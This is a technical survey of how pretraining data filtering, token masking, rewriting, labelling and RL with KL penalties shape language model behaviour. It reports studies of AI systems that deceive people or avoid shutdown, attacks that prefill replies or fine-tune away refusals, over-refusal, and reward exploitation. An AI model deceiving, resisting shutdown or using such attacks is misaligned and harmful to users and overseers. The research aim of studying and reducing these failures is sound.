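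Textbook-style data has also changed since phi-1. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) took a 200-billion-token mid-training mix and replaced its books, which were 8 percent of the mix, with synthetic textbooks. Language models planned a table of contents for each textbook and wrote the sections from source documents. The average score on 28 benchmarks rose by 1.09 points, but cutting the same textbooks into separate sections removed 1.02 points of that gain. Rewriting the source documents one by one, without planning a book, did no better than using the original books. The benefit therefore seems to come from putting related material in one long document, where each section is context for the next. However, each version was trained only once, so differences of about a point could be partly due to chance.

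Variety within the data may matter too. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a model with 3 billion parameters solve about 7,000 school mathematics problems, then trained it on its own correct solutions, mainly to prepare it for reinforcement learning. With one solution per problem, its accuracy on harder tests fell from 11.1 to 9.3 percent. With 64 per problem, using different approaches, its accuracy was 11.5 percent, although this version also trained on far more text.

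### Whether a model can surpass its experts

A base model learns to predict experts' mistakes along with everything else they write. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether a model trained this way can still do better than the people it learns from. The researchers took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the moves. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another on games between players rated up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

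The first two models reached a rating of around 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always makes its most probable move. They surpassed every player in their training data, but only at low temperatures. The third model did not surpass the players in its training data.

Suppose that in some position every expert plays the best move 60 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly among four other moves. A model that predicts the experts perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.60 and the others 0.10 each. At a temperature of 1, it plays as well as they do. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 0.60² / (0.60² + 4 × 0.10²) = 0.90. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, although no expert plays the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts.

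The same thing can happen with specialists. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings, another always finds it in endgames, and each chooses randomly among five moves elsewhere. If half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, each player finds the best move 60 percent of the time. In any position, the average of the two players gives the best move a probability of (1.00 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.60 and each other move 0.10. At a low temperature, the model would play both phases perfectly.

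Zhang and colleagues prove that a model using plain sampling cannot outscore the best expert when every expert is equally likely to have made any given move. The model's distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best one. The proof does not cover models that can tell from the context which expert to follow.

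Lowering the temperature makes a model's moves worse when most experts make the same mistake. If 40 percent of experts choose the best move in a position and 60 percent choose the same wrong move, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the model's probability of choosing the best move from 0.40 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always chooses the wrong move. If 60 percent of experts choose the best move in every other position, a near-zero temperature increases the overall share of best moves only when fewer than half of all positions are of the first kind.

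Shared errors may explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. In positions that came up often, moves varied less in the games with higher rating limits. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the comparison uses just three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where few positions recur.

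When low temperature helped, the improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning after a move from 37.8 to 40.0 percent on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Avoiding a few blunders can therefore add hundreds of rating points, even if most moves are still not the best ones.

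The weight of expert text in training, w, can determine which answer is most probable. Suppose that 70 percent of web writers repeat a misconception and 30 percent give the right answer, while 95 percent of experts are right. When the context gives no hint about the writer, the right answer has a probability of 0.30 × (1 − w) + 0.95 × w, which passes one half when w reaches about 31 percent. Sampling at a low temperature makes the misconception more common if w is below that threshold and rarer if w is above it. Choosing the most common answer among synthetic textbooks could also favor a misconception, since books written by one model are likely to share that model's errors.

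Prose is harder than chess because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, while a chess move has one standard notation. Suppose that 60 percent of writers are right but open their answers in four equally common ways, while the other 40 percent are wrong and all open the same way. The most probable first token then belongs to the wrong answer, with a probability of 0.40 compared with 0.15 for each of the correct openings. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but those answers are short, so they can be worded in fewer ways.

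*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors "skill denoising". It distinguishes this from skill selection, which broadly means relying on whichever expert knows the subject, and from skill generalization, which means combining different experts' knowledge to do something none of them could do alone. In experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources.

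Denoising alone cannot produce ideas that the experts lack, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Denoising can also suppress good ideas that only a few experts have. If 5 percent of players find a brilliant move and 95 percent prefer the same ordinary one, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cuts the brilliant move's probability to about 0.3 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewards winning can instead make a rare move more common.

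## Removing, rewriting or labelling harmful text before and during pretraining

Adding expert writing to a corpus dilutes the harmful text without removing it, so developers may also change how the harmful text is used in training. They can drop the documents that contain it, exclude individual tokens from the training loss, or rewrite or label passages. Alternatively, they can leave the harmful text as it is and add new text that shows the behaviour they want.

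Suppose that among the documents in a corpus that share some context, 30 percent continue with instructions for causing harm, 60 percent with ordinary discussion and 10 percent with a warning. The table shows what an ideal estimator would learn after each intervention if a flawless classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) had found the harmful passages.

| Intervention | Harmful instructions | Ordinary discussion | Warning |
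|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Drop the harmful documents | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Mask the harmful tokens | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Rewrite the harmful passages as warnings | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Label every passage, then ask for "good" text | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Double the number of documents with new warnings | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Dropping, masking and labelling give the same numbers here but produce different models. Dropping a document removes its harmless parts too, while masking keeps them. Labelling keeps everything, so the model also learns a distribution for text labelled "bad", in which harmful instructions have a probability of 1. Inserting text doesn't require anyone to find the harmful passages, but it only makes the model less likely to produce them.

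### Dropping documents and masking tokens

Real classifiers miss some harmful text. Suppose that 2 percent of documents are harmful and a filter removes 90 percent of them. Without any context, the chance of a harmful document falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. But some prompts have wording that is 1,000 times as common in harmful documents as in others. A model that matched its training distribution exactly would continue such a prompt as a harmful document 95 percent of the time before filtering and 67 percent of the time after. A filter would have to catch 99.9 percent of harmful documents to bring that figure down to 2 percent.

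*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found a similar pattern with a related method, training pretrained models further on selected text. The models produced toxic text less often when they wrote without a prompt, but some prompts still led to it. The experiments with invented biographies showed that a network may never learn facts that appear too rarely, so filtering before pretraining can work better than the calculation suggests.

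*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models whose parameters anyone can download, offers encouraging evidence for dropping documents. According to Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the study used a list of telltale terms to filter the corpus of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered model was ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. In adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker trains a model further to give it a forbidden ability.

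Filtering whole documents is imprecise, though. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from English pages that quoted French phrases. A document-level filter must either remove such a page entirely or leave the French phrases in.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. Their models were too small to show much dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages. In one version of the method, loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them:

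loss = −sum over positions t of mₜ × log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

Masking has the effect shown in the table when only some of the possible continuations are medical. When all of them are, the loss doesn't constrain the prediction, so patterns from the rest of the corpus determine it. For example, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

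The experiments covered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents left it as bad as one trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. At 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3 to 50 percent. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens consistently reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

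Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Their results also depend on accurate labels. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

Current practice can be much simpler than this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that anyone can download, with 501 billion parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Most of the filtering was for quality. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut the English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. For safety, Reflection AI removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information, and it plans to add detection tailored to individual harms. Beam refuses or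 redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, but those figures also reflect extensive safety training after pretraining, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

### Rewriting text and inserting new text

Removing harmful text from the training data also removes the facts in it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages to explain the danger or the history. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker politely declines a request and gives reasons, then turned those dialogues into educational articles.

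If a developer turns documents that discuss dangerous requests into refusals by rewriting them, the model trains on many examples of how such a text continues, all of them safe. Dropping all of these documents instead would leave the model with no examples of how such a text continues.

Maini and colleagues combined rewriting with filtering and labels to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Attempts to get harmful output from it succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent without these measures. The measures did not lower its scores on standard tests, though it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

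Adding new text to the training data can also change how a model behaves when it writes as a particular character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the character of an AI assistant. Web text includes science fiction about hostile machines and research papers about models that deceive their developers, and a base model may draw on both when it continues a text about an AI system.

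To test the idea, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model they filtered out most text about AI, replacing about 9 percent of the data. For two others they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 percent of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions.

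| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the new documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question in the first column had about 2,800 new documents that closely matched its scenario, so that column partly measures how well the models remembered the documents. The second column is better evidence because the researchers wrote no documents for its scenarios. Adding good examples also worked much better there than removing text about AI.

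Text that makes up 1 percent of the corpus can have this much influence because few other documents cover the same situations. Suppose such situations made up 0.1 percent of the original corpus and the AI system chose badly in 45 percent of them. Adding ten times as much text in which it always chose well would reduce the share of bad choices to 0.45 × 0.1 / 1.1, or 4.1 percent. Filtering changes the model's prediction of how the AI system will choose only by removing evidence, so the prediction then depends on what the model has learned about other characters.

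With the added documents, the model averaged 45 percent on seven ability tests after fine-tuning, compared with 49 percent for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting well over a long series of steps.

### Labels before and after the text

Labels let a model learn from harmful text without imitating it by default. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with small models, which had 124 million parameters each and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. A program rated every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" marker before sentences with acceptable ratings and a "bad" marker before the rest. When started with the good marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary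 pretraining. The same program also scored the output, so the test would not reveal any kind of toxicity that the program failed to recognize.

Korbak and colleagues repeated the test on leaks of personal information and on badly formatted code. They also compared labels with other methods, such as dropping documents and unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability p of each token in a bad sentence by raising log(1 − p). Labels gave the best or one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks, although dropping documents produced slightly better-formatted code.

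An ideal estimator trained on labelled text and asked for good text would give the same distribution as one trained on good text alone. Labels presumably have an advantage because real training falls short of this ideal. A network can learn grammar and facts from bad sentences too, and a filtered corpus is smaller, so the researchers had to repeat its documents to reach the same number of tokens. But a model trained with labels still contains the distribution for bad text, and anyone who can put the bad marker into the context can sample from it.

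A label can also come after the text it describes. The chain rule gives the probability of a passage and its label in two ways:

P(label) × P(text | label) = P(text) × P(label | text)

Placing a label before a passage trains the model to write the kind of text the label describes, while placing it after the passage trains the model to judge text and leaves the passage's probability unchanged.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used labels of this later kind in a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. Each document was split into segments of around 100 words, and a small classifier added a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each segment. An end marker followed every "Unsafe", so the model learned to stop there. In the example at the start of this section, the model would still begin harmful instructions in 30 percent of samples. If it labelled 91 percent of these "Unsafe",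 it would continue past the verdict in only 2.7 percent of samples. However, the segment labelled unsafe would already be in the output unless another program withheld it.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this way and then fine-tuned it on replies with the same kind of verdicts. It recognized 91.2 percent of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4 percent for a model that had seen verdicts only during fine-tuning. It also raised slightly more false alarms.

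For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues instead inserted a harmfulness tag into unsafe passages. According to Li and colleagues, the tag's position was random, so it could come before or after the harmful part. A sampling program called SafeBeam then steers the output away from continuations where the tag is likely to come next. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a version that develops ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. In its tests with SafeBeam, models given the safety measures earlier in pretraining answered ordinary instructions more helpfully but also refused slightly more of them.

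### Whether a model can produce what it never read

The main argument for filtering is that a model can't produce what it never learned. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, accept that a model can't produce information missing from pretraining unless later training or the context supplies it. The context is a serious exception because many current models can search the web. Rathi and Radford report that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did not protect against attackers who put the relevant information in the model's context, while safeguards added after pretraining did.

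A model may also work out the missing information from text that the filter allowed. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. In that world, "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text and then fine-tuned them to refuse harmful questions.

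All the models refused direct requests. The researchers then attacked them either by writing the first word or marker of the reply and letting the model continue, or by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, which can weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success when the attacker starts the reply | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
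| Harmful statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of harmful effects removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models could answer the harmful question by combining two things they had learned. They had read that drug B leads to heart failure, and harmless examples, such as drugs that lower blood pressure, had taught them to go from an effect back to its cause. Removing every mention of harmful effects prevented this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. With safety verdicts, that accuracy was 75.0 percent.

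This shows that filtering can fail even with a perfect classifier, but not how often that happens with real dangers. In the artificial world, each harmful answer is one step away from a permitted fact, and the corpus is full of examples of that step. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a filter could remove several of the facts they depend on. But large models combine facts much better than these small ones do.

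Another objection is that models need some harmful text to recognize what they should avoid. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this by pretraining models on different amounts of toxic text. With more toxic text, models became better at identifying toxicity, and their internal representation of it overlapped less with those of other concepts. These models initially produced more toxic output, but detoxification worked better on them. The reduced overlap would explain this, because changing how a model handles toxicity would then disrupt less of what else it had learned. However, too much toxic text in the corpus can make toxicity harder to control.

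A result from Rathi and Radford seems to conflict with this. They fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed had learned less about medicine but was easier to train to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

Their explanation is that medical text contains many terms a filtered model has hardly ever seen in training, so the model only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. A toxic sentence, however, may consist entirely of common words, and recognizing it requires examples of how people use those words to insult or threaten. In support of this, the filtered models were almost as good as the unfiltered one at telling medical tokens from others, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.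 The explanation doesn't account for why the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Distinguishing knowledge from dispositions resolves much of the dispute. Filtering is most promising for knowledge that is specialized, easy to identify and unnecessary for legitimate work. A disposition is a tendency to use knowledge in a certain way, such as to insult or deceive people. To discuss insults or detect fraud, a model needs much of the knowledge that an abusive or dishonest writer would use. Labels and good examples suit dispositions better because they change how the model behaves without removing its ability to represent the alternatives. For example, the well-behaved AI systems in the documents by Tice and colleagues often considered the bad action before rejecting it.

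### What survives later fine-tuning

Knowledge and dispositions are also tested differently after pretraining. An attacker who wants missing knowledge has to train it back in. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text this took at 1.8 billion parameters. They compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a procedure for erasing knowledge from a finished model. The unlearned model caught up with an unfiltered model fastest. Models filtered by dropping medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up, those trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with removal needed 13 times as many. Removal thus took about four times as much text to undo as masking, probably because a model trained with masking still receives medical terms as input and learns something about them from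 the words that follow.

Filtering therefore makes a forbidden ability harder to restore, but an attacker with the right text and enough computing power can still restore it. Developers can also restore it deliberately, and Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and training the missing material back into a second version for trusted users.

Even the developer's own fine-tuning could undo dispositions learned in pretraining. However, Korbak and colleagues found that using labels only during fine-tuning, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, reduced toxicity much less than using them throughout pretraining. This suggests that habits from pretraining are hard to remove, which would also help good habits last.

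Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still chose badly in 34 percent of scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI systems. The model whose training data included text about badly behaved AI systems also did better than the model trained on the ordinary corpus, which fits the idea that some exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. The fine-tuning data dealt mainly with misuse by users, not with deception or power-seeking by AI systems, so more targeted fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

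The good examples still helped when they were added late. A model trained on them only in the last 1 percent of training before fine-tuning chose badly in 15.2 percent of scenarios after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2 percent for a model trained on them throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Neither version prevented emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

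In a harder test, Li and colleagues deliberately attacked several models by fine-tuning them on harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success rose above 75 percent for SafeLM and for a model with ordinary safety training, and SafeLM stayed above 60 percent even with SafeBeam. For the model with safety verdicts, it was 7 percent. The 7 percent result applies only if the developer controls the fine-tuning service, mixes about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data and starts each reply with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without those last two measures, attack success against this model rose to 79.5 percent, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from 0 to 20.75 percent. An attacker who downloads the model can skip both measures, so verdicts in pretraining offer little protection in that case.

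### Filtering as censorship

A government can use the same filters to remove history or political opinion. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese AI companies start by filtering out politically "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had shaped the text available in that language. So a developer can pass on a government's censorship unintentionally.

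Few organizations can afford to filter a corpus and train a large model on it, but Ball and Hackemann regard the resulting changes as more fundamental than those made by later training. These changes can also be harder for users to notice, because a model that has never read about an event may omit it, whereas users can tell from a refusal that a restriction exists.

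## Raising the probability of good replies

A base model gives replies roughly the probabilities they would have in human writing, even if its developer chooses the corpus carefully. To turn it into an assistant, developers raise the probability of good replies directly, either by training the model on examples of good replies or by scoring the replies it writes itself.

### Learning from example replies

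In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the cross-entropy loss counts only the tokens of the example reply:

loss = −sum over reply tokens t of log p(token t | prompt, earlier reply tokens)

Masking the loss on the prompt means training the model only on the replies. Without the mask, a model trained on whole conversations also learns to write the user's questions. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks calls forgetting to mask the prompt by far the most common mistake he sees in experimental work on alignment (making models behave as intended).

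In the example tree from the first section, the first token was "Sure" with probability 0.60, "Sorry" with 0.30 and "Well" with 0.10. Suppose the model takes one training step on an example reply that begins with "Sorry". A step of size 1 on the logits raises the logit of "Sorry" by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and lowers each of the others by its token's probability, 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.10 for "Well". After softmax, the probabilities are 0.32 for "Sure", 0.59 for "Sorry" and 0.09 for "Well". Real steps are much smaller, and they change parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so they affect other replies too.

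With enough fine-tuning steps, the model approaches the proportions of different replies in the examples, just as a base model approaches the proportions of different text in its corpus. If 2 percent of the example replies are bad, a model that matches the examples perfectly will write bad replies 2 percent of the time.

Developers often need few examples of good replies to fine-tune a model. According to *Lecture 2* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a single domain, although developers also use millions. Pretraining has presumably taught the model most of what it needs to write such replies.

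SFT treats all departures from the examples alike. Suppose two models both give "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, but one gives the remaining 0.10 to "Unfortunately" and the other gives it to "Sure". Their loss on "Sorry" is the same, though the second model is probably more dangerous. To tell them apart, developers have to score the models' own replies.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply may come from an automatic check, such as running code, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

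Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that a model trained only to maximise its expected reward should end up giving all its probability to the highest-scoring reply. They call this distribution collapse. A perfect reward would not prevent it, because giving any probability to the second-best reply lowers the expected reward. Researchers have seen milder forms of collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code, where the models' output became less fluent and more repetitive.

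The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With p₀ for the starting model's distribution and p for the new one, training tries to maximise

J(p) = expected reward under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from where it started. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less the reward influences it. In practice, the training program can subtract β × log[p(y)/p₀(y)] from the reward of each sampled reply y.

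The best possible distribution has an exact formula. Let r(y) be the reward for reply y, and define

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[p\*(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

J(p) = sum over y of p(y) × {r(y) − β log[p(y)/p₀(y)]} = β log Z − β × KL(p, p\*)

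The first term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when p equals p\*, so p\* is the distribution that maximises J.

### The formula on the example tree

In the example tree, 9.3 percent of replies were bad. Let each bad reply have a reward of −3 and every other reply a reward of 0, with β = 1. The formula multiplies the probability of each bad reply by exp(−3) = 0.0498 and leaves the others alone, and then Z rescales everything:

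Z = 0.907 + 0.093 × 0.0498 = 0.9116

The new bad total is 0.00463 / 0.9116 = 0.0051, or about 0.5 percent.

| First token | Probability before | Probability after | Risk of a bad continuation before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.600 | 0.596 | 10% | 0.55% |
| "Sorry" | 0.300 | 0.326 | 1% | 0.05% |
| "Well" | 0.100 | 0.078 | 30% | 2.1% |
| All replies | 1.000 | 1.000 | 9.3% | 0.51% |

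The reward applies to whole replies, but it also changes the probabilities of their first tokens. A first token's new probability is its old probability times the average of exp(r/β) over its continuations, divided by Z. For "Well", that average is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.0498 = 0.715, so its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.715 / 0.9116 = 0.078. The probability of "Sure" hardly changes because nine in ten of its continuations were already harmless.

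The relative probabilities of any two harmless replies stay the same, as do those of any two bad ones. So almost a third of the remaining bad replies still start with "Well". The formula only reweights replies that the starting model could already produce.

Some bad replies remain at the optimum because removing them all would increase the penalty for diverging from the starting model by more than it would increase the reward. At the optimum, the expected reward is −0.015 and the divergence is 0.077. A model with no bad replies would have an expected reward of 0 but a divergence of at least 0.098. The reward would rise by 0.015, while the penalty would rise by at least 0.020.

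The remaining risk depends on the ratio of reward to β. With the same reward of −3 for bad replies, their total probability is 3.6 percent at β = 3 and 0.025 percent at β = 0.5. Reducing it to one in a million at β = 1 would require a reward of about −11.5, and no finite reward would bring it to exactly zero.

### Tuning as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which also raised the probability of a careless coder after each bug. The starting model gives the prior, the probabilities before any new evidence. The factor exp(r(y)/β) acts as the strength of the evidence for each reply, and p\* is the updated distribution.

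In the example tree, the reward of −3 has the same effect as keeping only replies approved by an inspector who passes every harmless reply but only 4.98 percent of the bad ones. A reply drawn from the starting model passes with probability 0.9116, which is Z, and is bad but still passes with probability 0.00463. The chance that a passing reply is bad is therefore 0.00463 / 0.9116, or 0.51 percent. Halving β is equivalent to requiring replies to pass two independent inspections, since exp(−6) is exp(−3) squared.

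On this reading, SFT would also have p\* as its target if a developer used the replies that passed as examples. But SFT minimises KL(p\*, p), while reinforcement learning minimises KL(p, p\*), and the order matters when a network cannot match the target exactly. If the target gives a good reply a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it only 0.001, that reply adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the first divergence and slightly reduces the second. If the model instead gives 0.1 to a reply that should have 0.001, that reply adds 0.46 to the second divergence. SFT therefore tends to produce a model that covers everything in the examples, while reinforcement learning tends to produce one that avoids what the target makes rare, even if it loses some good replies.

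Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that training on rewards without a penalty for departing from the original model causes collapse, and that some methods work well by matching a target distribution without using reinforcement learning.

Other researchers regard the penalty as a convenience that keeps the model trying different replies during training and slows its change so that the reward model remains accurate. They see no problem with a model settling on one reply, because someone who asks a question usually wants the best answer, and developers can reward variety directly where it matters. Korbak and colleagues concede that only the best output may matter for a translation or a summary, but they note that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty.

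Much of this disagreement depends on how far the reward can be trusted. If mathematics answers can be checked reliably, there is little reason to preserve the starting model's wrong ones. But false statements can also earn a reward for sounding truthful, and keeping the model close to human writing limits how far it can exploit this flaw.

The penalty also makes the choice of starting model matter, since p₀ multiplies every reward factor. *Select Before Use* (2026) tested this for training on preference pairs. In one widely used recipe, choosing a better starting model raised the rate at which judges preferred the tuned model's replies by up to 67.6 percent relative to the baselines, after a correction for length. The paper's explanation is that SFT trains a model to imitate good replies, which does not necessarily make it good at telling them from bad ones.

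### Where real training departs from the formula

A reward model can be wrong, and the exponential magnifies its mistakes. Suppose one in a thousand replies is nonsense that the reward model wrongly gives a score of 10, while all other replies get 0. At β = 1, the weight of the nonsense is multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000, and it takes up 96 percent of the optimal distribution. At β = 5, it takes up 0.7 percent. A strong penalty protects against such errors, but it also weakens the effect of correct rewards.

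Bad replies that the reward model misses also limit how low the bad total can go. If the reward model in the example tree mistakenly gives a tenth of the bad replies a reward of 0, the optimal bad total at β = 1 is 1.5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Lowering β can't bring it below 1.0 percent, because the missed replies get the same reward as the harmless ones.

People often disagree about which reply is better. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which the people comparing replies agreed 68 and 72 percent of the time. Those people came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, so their preferences may not represent everyone's.

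Training may also fail to reach p\* even with a perfect reward. There may be no setting of the network's parameters that produces exactly that distribution, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. A developer who sees a tuned model misbehave needs to know which occurred, because a better reward won't fix a poor approximation.

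Reinforcement learning also depends on which replies the model samples. If a bad reply has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 training samples have less than a 10 percent chance of including it. If it is never sampled, the reward can lower its probability only indirectly, through training on similar replies. Good replies that are equally rare are just as hard to reinforce.

Korbak and colleagues also mention a regularity that their account leaves unexplained. Researchers at Anthropic found that the average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula does produce this relation in one special case. If the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and training passes through the optimal distributions for smaller and smaller β, then

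gain in average reward = σ × √(2 × KL(p, p₀))

Nothing guarantees that real training follows this path, but the observation is at least compatible with the theory.

### Prompting, filtering and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to condition a distribution, which means restricting it to texts that meet some requirement c. The conditioned distribution gives each text that meets c the probability P(text) / P(c), where P(c) is the total probability of all such texts, and gives every other text zero.

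A prompt conditions the model on tokens that are known in advance. For example, "Mary had a little" restricts the distribution to texts that begin with those words, and sampling from the result takes no extra work. But many useful requirements, such as "this story never involves violence" or "people will rate this reply as friendly", are not equivalent to any fixed set of tokens. A developer can prompt the model for a peaceful story, but this only conditions it on the request, and some texts that begin with such a request continue with a violent story.

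Filtering can impose any requirement that a program or a person can check. The system samples a reply, discards it if it fails the check, and tries again. In the example tree, a perfect check would remove every bad reply and take 1 / 0.907 = 1.10 attempts on average. If only one reply in a million met the requirement, filtering would take a million attempts on average. For example, if a text must begin with the factors of a very large number, checking them takes one multiplication, but the model may almost never guess them.

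Fine-tuning moves this computation into training. In principle, it can produce any target distribution that gives no probability to texts the starting model rules out, because a developer could set the reward to β × log[target(y)/p₀(y)]. It can also imitate a prompt if the developer gives a very large reward to texts that begin with the prompt's words. In practice, it works best for requirements that are easy to judge and that the starting model already meets fairly often.

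| Method | What it conditions on | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tokens known in advance | Almost none | The model ignores the request |
| Filtering | Anything a checker can test | Repeated sampling for every reply | The checker misses bad replies, or good ones are too rare |
| Fine-tuning | Anything a reward can score | Training, once | The model generalises in an unexpected way |

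Developers often combine filtering with fine-tuning. In the method the RLHF Book calls rejection sampling, the current model generates several replies to each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and developers then run SFT on those. Meta used this method for its Llama 2 chat models.

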